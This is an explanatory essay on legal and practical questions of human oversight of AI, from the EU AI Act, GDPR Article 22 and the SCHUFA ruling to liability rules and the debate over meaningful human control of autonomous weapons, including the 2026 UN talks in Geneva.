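| 2 August 2028 | AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for use by public authorities |

Except for systems intended for public authorities, a system already on the market when the oversight rules take effect for it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later sales of the same model. If a company sold its first aneurysm detector in 2027, a private clinic could buy the same model in 2030, and neither would have to comply with the oversight rules. Companies that often retrain their software may lose the exemption sooner, so it gives them a reason to put off improvements.

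### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

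The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by buying a credit score from another company, having a clerk sign each refusal and saying that a human decided. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret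 Article 22.

The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

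The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, OQ could not have obtained that information from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

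The ruling is based on the score's influence rather than the clerk's formal role, but that influence may differ from one applicant to another. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have low scores and the bank refuses 196 of them. It also refuses 240 of the 800 with good scores, for other reasons. By Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, the bank's staff have a causal share of 0.74, which suggests that people largely make the decisions. But that share is an average over all applicants, and an applicant with a low score has only a 2% chance of a loan. The CJEU's approach fits her position better than the average does, because her score almost completely determines the decision before anyone at the bank reads her application.

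The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate reform of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the change would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The campaign network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position in October. It must now negotiate the final law with the Parliament.

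### Is a capable overseer better than a compulsory signature?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than the rule Article 22 seems to contain. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, so a hospital could comply by making someone a gate, even if she approves everything. Article 14 requires that someone be able to oversee the system effectively, so a supervisor who is only a switch can satisfy it if she is prepared and able to intervene.

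Suppose one hospital requires a radiologist to sign every report, but its radiologists are overworked and notice only 5% of the AI detector's false marks. A second hospital sends reports out automatically under a trained supervisor, who catches 60% of false marks when she is at her desk. If she is away a quarter of the time, she still catches 45% overall. That is nine times the first hospital's rate, even though only the first hospital guarantees that a person is involved in every report.

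The claim is weaker as a comparison of how the two laws work in practice. European data protection authorities have held in guidelines since 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, even a genuine decision by a bank may not protect the company that produced the score. Baum and Laux mention the ruling but criticize only the Article's wording.

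Article 22 can forbid an automated decision altogether, and it gives the person affected rights, such as the right to contest the result. Article 14 sets requirements for how companies build a system and leaves enforcement mainly to regulators. OQ could use Article 22 to ask why she had been refused a loan, but an Article 14 safeguard such as a well-designed stop button at SCHUFA would have done little to help her.

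The AI Act does not always prefer a supervisor who can stop the system to a person who must approve its output. For biometric matches, it requires two competent people to approve each match before anyone acts on it. When delay does little harm, competent prior approval is safer than a signature or a supervisor alone. Baum and Laux are right that a person's presence is a poor legal test, but the remedy is to require competence in whichever role suits the decision.

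### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

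A clerk who signs whatever the score suggests would probably fail this test, so the UK's definition is harder to evade than the wording of Article 22 alone. But the same Act relaxed the rule for decisions that fail the test. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

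The UK approach may reduce sham human involvement, because a lender that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to employ a clerk who adds nothing. But more people will receive decisions that nobody has considered, and their protection will depend on their noticing an error and having the time and confidence to challenge it.

In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office also called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight. Countries that signed it would still need a legal test of when a person is in control.

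### What the law asks about automation bias

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not require anyone to prevent it. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual or a warning on the screen.

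Awareness of the bias may make little difference. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but planted errors still misled them. A regulator would also find it hard to prove that an overseer was unaware of the bias, or that the bias caused a particular mistake. The radiologist might have accepted the false mark because she deferred to the software, because she was in a hurry or because the bulge looked like an aneurysm.

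Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act places too much of this duty on providers. The company that makes the detector controls how certain a mark looks on the screen, but the hospital controls how many scans the radiologist reads and what happens to her if she disagrees. They suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to it. The requirements could then improve as the research does, although the evidence on remedies is still mixed.

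The Digital Omnibus has weakened the related duty to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy". Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support its development, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty burdened small companies too much. The duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems remains, so the change matters most for systems outside that category.

### How could anyone test compliance?

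Langer, Lazar and Baum (2026), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe a dilemma for regulators. Checklists are simple but may not show much about whether oversight works. Testing overseers empirically is more informative, but it takes time and money and has to be done for each setting.

A checklist might require the detector to have an override button and the hospital to name an overseer who has attended a course. A hospital could meet these requirements without giving the overseer time to look at the scans. If she never intervened, its logs would not show whether she had been watching.

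A test with planted errors would have to be large. Suppose a hospital plants 40 false marks and the radiologist dismisses 30. Her detection rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. This is enough to show that she catches more than half of the false marks, but not that she meets a standard of 80%. The hospital must also count how many correct marks she dismisses, because someone who dismissed every mark would catch every error. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, she may also be more alert during the test than on a normal day.

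In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues ask questions about an overseer that could help explain a poor result. If she misses errors because the display hides the detector's uncertainty, the provider should fix the display. If she spots errors when she has five minutes but not when she has two, the hospital should change her workload. A test that varied one condition at a time could therefore show whether the provider or the hospital had failed in its duty.

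Two difficulties would remain even with a large budget. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask when organisations should repeat their tests, since a software update or a change of staff can make old results irrelevant. There is also no agreed pass mark, and the Act's terms, such as "effectively" and "proportionate", do not provide one. A sensible starting point would be to require checklists for every high-risk system and reserve empirical tests for those where an undetected error could lead to someone's death or loss of liberty.

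### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that lawmakers rely too much on human overseers, because all of these policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's output well and correct its mistakes, and the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

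If he is right, these rules fail to help and also do harm. A government agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Because the promise of oversight makes the algorithm look acceptable, the agency adopts a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When something goes wrong, people blame the official who accepted the output instead of the agency's leaders or the company that sold the tool.

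Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all. It would also have to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and adding a human signature would not be enough. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires human oversight in addition to a sound system. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and risk management, and deployers must suspend a system that appears dangerous. Many public bodies will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. This answers part of Green's objection, but for most of the uses listed in Annex III, providers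 assess their own compliance, and the Act does not explicitly require them to show by experiment that overseers catch errors.

Another reply is that the evidence against overseers is too mixed to support Green's argument. In the experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people improved on the AI's bird identifications but made its judgements of hotel reviews worse. A general rule against relying on overseers would exclude the useful ones. Green's proposal allows human oversight where evidence supports it, so the dispute is about who must produce that evidence and when.

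Institutions can also fail, because few citizens have time to study a welfare agency's validation report and a majority may approve a system that treats a minority badly. Green's proposal also concerns governments, and a private bank has no voters to consult, though a regulator could review its evidence instead. Even an approved system needs someone who can stop it when it fails in a way that nobody predicted. The best case for Green's view is therefore that an institution should decide whether a system is good enough to use before relying on people to catch the remaining failures.

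### Who pays for the harm?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 determines who must compensate the patient who had a stroke. She could sue the hospital or the radiologist for malpractice under national law, but she would usually have to prove that someone was careless. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The patient could also claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury and certain other damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The patient would have to show that the detector was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

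A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect or than the law requires. People do not expect a detector to be perfect, so one false mark does not prove a defect. But the Directive helps claimants who cannot inspect the software. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once Article 14 applies to the detector, a missing oversight feature could therefore help the patient win her case.

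The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Under the Directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, though national law may let it recover part of the money from that person. This makes it harder for a company to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone, at least for compensation.

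These rules would not help OQ, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses such as those from a refused loan. The GDPR gives people a separate right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules. OQ would have to prove the breach and the damage, and a court might find that she would have been refused the loan even without the breach.

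## What does human control mean for weapons?

The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. Armed forces must instead follow their own governments' policies and the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. This law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No treaty specifies how much control a person must have over a weapon that chooses its own targets.

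### From a promise to a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" was a response to a promise by the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that the Ministry of Defence's doctrine was more ambiguous. The doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a person, who authorises any attack. It added that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and would be legal if its software properly assessed the law's requirements.

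Article 36 argued that someone always sets a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little. It asked the government to commit to meaningful control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why an object has been suggested as a target.
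- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

An attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought. As Article 36 (2015) later wrote, control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

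Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shorter phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. For example, an officer who can switch a fleet of drones on and off controls the system but may not control any of its attacks.

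Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that meaningful control has three components:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

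Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that would not condemn weapons that armies have long used without controversy. In 2014, a group of robotics experts and campaigners proposed that a commander must have "full" awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody can call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have attacked places they could not fully see since the invention of the catapult. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting their rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them, and supervising them with the ability to turn them off.

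This definition is looser than Article 36's, because one conscious decision to activate a weapon can cover many shots. It also leaves open whether meaningful control is a new legal requirement or only a way to comply with existing law. The think tank behind the paper told UN delegates that its analysis did not settle whether states should adopt the concept at all (CNAS, 2015). In 2019 states endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus ends there, since even supporters of meaningful control disagree about what it requires.

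### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States refers to human judgment instead of human control. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

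The directive permits autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, but it sets conditions. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it needs testing again.

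Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres for six hours and can attack several tanks in turn. The directive would allow this if the drone passed its tests and reviews and a commander judged the mission lawful. Article 36 would object that nobody considers the individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre's components might allow it in an empty desert, where a commander can know enough in advance, but probably not near a town. The directive also requires testing, which Article 36's three requirements do not mention. Testing matters because even a well-informed operator who deliberately starts an attack lacks control if the weapon malfunctions.

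The difference in wording also matters for contracts. In early 2026, the US government pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon under which its models would reportedly not direct autonomous weapons independently where human control was required. Such a promise adds no restrictions beyond those in other rules, and the directive does not require manual control.

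### One strike, from search to impact

Suppose an army sends a drone to find and destroy a self-propelled gun, a cannon mounted on a tracked vehicle, in farmland near the front. A person can exercise control at five points.

| Point of control | What a person decides | How the control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The drone may attack only self-propelled guns | Its software mistakes a tractor for a gun |
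| Area | It may search only these fields | Civilians have moved in since the last survey |
| Duration | It must stop searching after half an hour | Conditions change within the half hour |
| Authorisation | It may attack this particular object | The operator has no way to check what the object is |
| Abort | It must break off the attack | The enemy jams the radio link, or there is too little time |

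A commander exercises a form of anticipatory control by setting the target type, area and duration before launch. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging whether a weapon is under meaningful human control by three similar factors: time, geography and discernment. Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that people defend some existing automatic weapons as lawful by arguing that the operator understands the sensor and controls where or how long it works.

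These limits can matter as much as the software. Suppose the drone mistakes one tractor in 100 for a gun. If it passes ten tractors in half an hour and finds no gun, there is about a 10% chance that it will attack a tractor. If the commander lets it search for five hours and it passes 100 tractors, the chance rises to 63% with the same software.

An operator needs a working link to the drone to authorise or abort an attack, and aborting also takes time. A drone that starts its dive 400 metres away at 40 metres per second hits its target ten seconds later. If the video arrives one second late and the operator needs five seconds to recognise that the target is a tractor, she has four seconds left to stop the attack. If the dive starts 200 metres away, the drone hits the tractor before she recognises it.

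As Horowitz and Scharre point out, people could not abort most earlier weapons either, but a gunner who fires an ordinary shell has already chosen where it should land. A searching drone selects its target after launch, so without human authorisation or a way to abort, nobody decides whether to attack that particular object.

### When all the information comes from the machine

If a person must authorise each attack, the drone cannot attack without her, but she may still have little influence over what it attacks. Suppose her screen shows a blurred grey shape in a box labelled "self-propelled gun, 94%". If she cannot tell what the shape is, she can only go by the label. Approving every attack then has the same result as letting the drone decide, and refusing some at random is as likely to spare a real gun as a tractor the drone has mistaken for one. Under Douer and Meyer's entropy measure,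 which they first applied to a weapon, her share of causal responsibility would be near zero if she sensibly followed a machine much better than she is at telling targets from non-targets.

Horowitz and Scharre describe an apparent counterexample. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet they think he has meaningful control. They explain that he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, rather than firing by reflex whenever a light comes on. For example, he may know that no friendly aircraft should be in the area.

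Information from a machine can support real control if the person has something to check it against. Suppose a drone requests permission for 100 attacks, of which 90 are on guns and ten on tractors. An operator who sees only the drone's labels and approves everything will hit all ten tractors. Another operator also has a report that farmers are harvesting two of the fields. She refuses the 12 requests from those fields, which involve seven tractors and five guns, so she hits only three tractors.

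An army that relies on automated identification can also kill people on its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite the incidents as a real example of a weapon striking targets its operators never meant to attack.

### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

In a few instances, armies have already used armed drones that strike without human direction, but not yet widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

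*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes how, in about 2024, ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" within the chosen area.

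As a manufacturer, Kokhanovskyy has an interest in making his product sound capable, so his word is weak evidence of how well the software identified anyone. If the drones really attack everything in the area, humans control almost nothing except the choice of area. Such an attack may be lawful if the area contains only enemy fighters, but the law of war also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. His remark gives no reason to think the drones could recognise them.

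In the second case, in July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip.

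The drone evidently flew without human direction, but its software did not necessarily select people as targets. It may have recognised the tanks correctly and hit the building on the way, as a badly guided missile might. People still chose the type of target and the place. If the station served only civilians, that choice was unlawful regardless of how well the drone flew.

Jamming makes such cases more likely because it gives armies a reason to build drones that work without radio links. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that after a jammed mission, nobody may be able to verify what the drone detected or attacked. Investigators can then examine only the decisions people made before launch.

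### What Geneva decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Much of the argument has been about the word "control". The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care". The group's final report in September used "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer directly modifies "control". Greece preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript,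 Turkey said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

Member states then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

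The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was cut back. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result matches the news reports. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

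The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, disagreed. It regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

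The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

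Even a written promise to keep humans involved in the decision might change little. A commander who sets a drone's target type and search area is involved in the decision, so the United States could keep that promise without amending its directive. China had told a CCW meeting in September that it supported further rules and a new mandate reached by consensus, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

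### Ban, regulate or rely on existing law?

Some campaigners want to ban certain autonomous weapons outright. Two weeks after the conference, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argued for prohibiting those that target people. One argument for a ban, from Sparrow, is that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. Banning weapons by type of target also avoids having to decide how much control is "meaningful". But it would leave large gaps. A ban on anti-personnel weapons might not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people but was aimed at fuel tanks.

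Regulation could cover such cases by limiting where, when and against what an army may use an autonomous weapon. For example, a rule against autonomous searches near occupied buildings might have prevented the deaths in July. States can also combine regulation with a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed a draft that contained both prohibitions and regulations. Compliance is hard to check because an army can change a search area or time limit in software and the drone usually destroys itself. States could require the control station to record the settings before launch, which would at least preserve evidence of what people decided.

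Russia thinks existing law is enough. It told the September meeting that the law of war applies fully to weapons with AI and requires human control, but that each state should choose the form of that control. On this view, a commander who launches a drone without good reason to expect a lawful attack has failed to take the precautions that existing law requires. This is a sound reply to the claim that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum.

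It is weaker as a reason to reject new rules. The British doctrine and Article 36 drew opposite conclusions from the same body of law, which suggests that the law needs clarifying. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander whose drone killed unforeseeably, because international criminal law requires intent. A state can still owe compensation for an unlawful attack when no individual is guilty, but that gives commanders less reason to be careful.

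Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The usual argument is that a machine does not panic, tire or seek revenge, and may recognise a target better than a frightened soldier can. If so, requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths, just as a radiologist can make an accurate detector's results worse. Russia's statement gave no figures. A test of the claim would have to compare people and machines on the same missions, including ones where the enemy tries to deceive them.

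A lower error rate also might not reduce deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 5% of attacks, and drones do so in only 2%. If cheap drones let the army carry out 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 50 to 200. Thousands of drones with the same software may also make the same errors. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

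If machines prove more accurate, that would be a good reason to let them identify targets, and perhaps to stop requiring a person to confirm each one. Someone would still have to decide where they may search and for how long, and judge whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it may cause. Article 36 argued that this last question has no technical solution, because the law does not define how much harm is excessive and leaves people to make a moral judgement.
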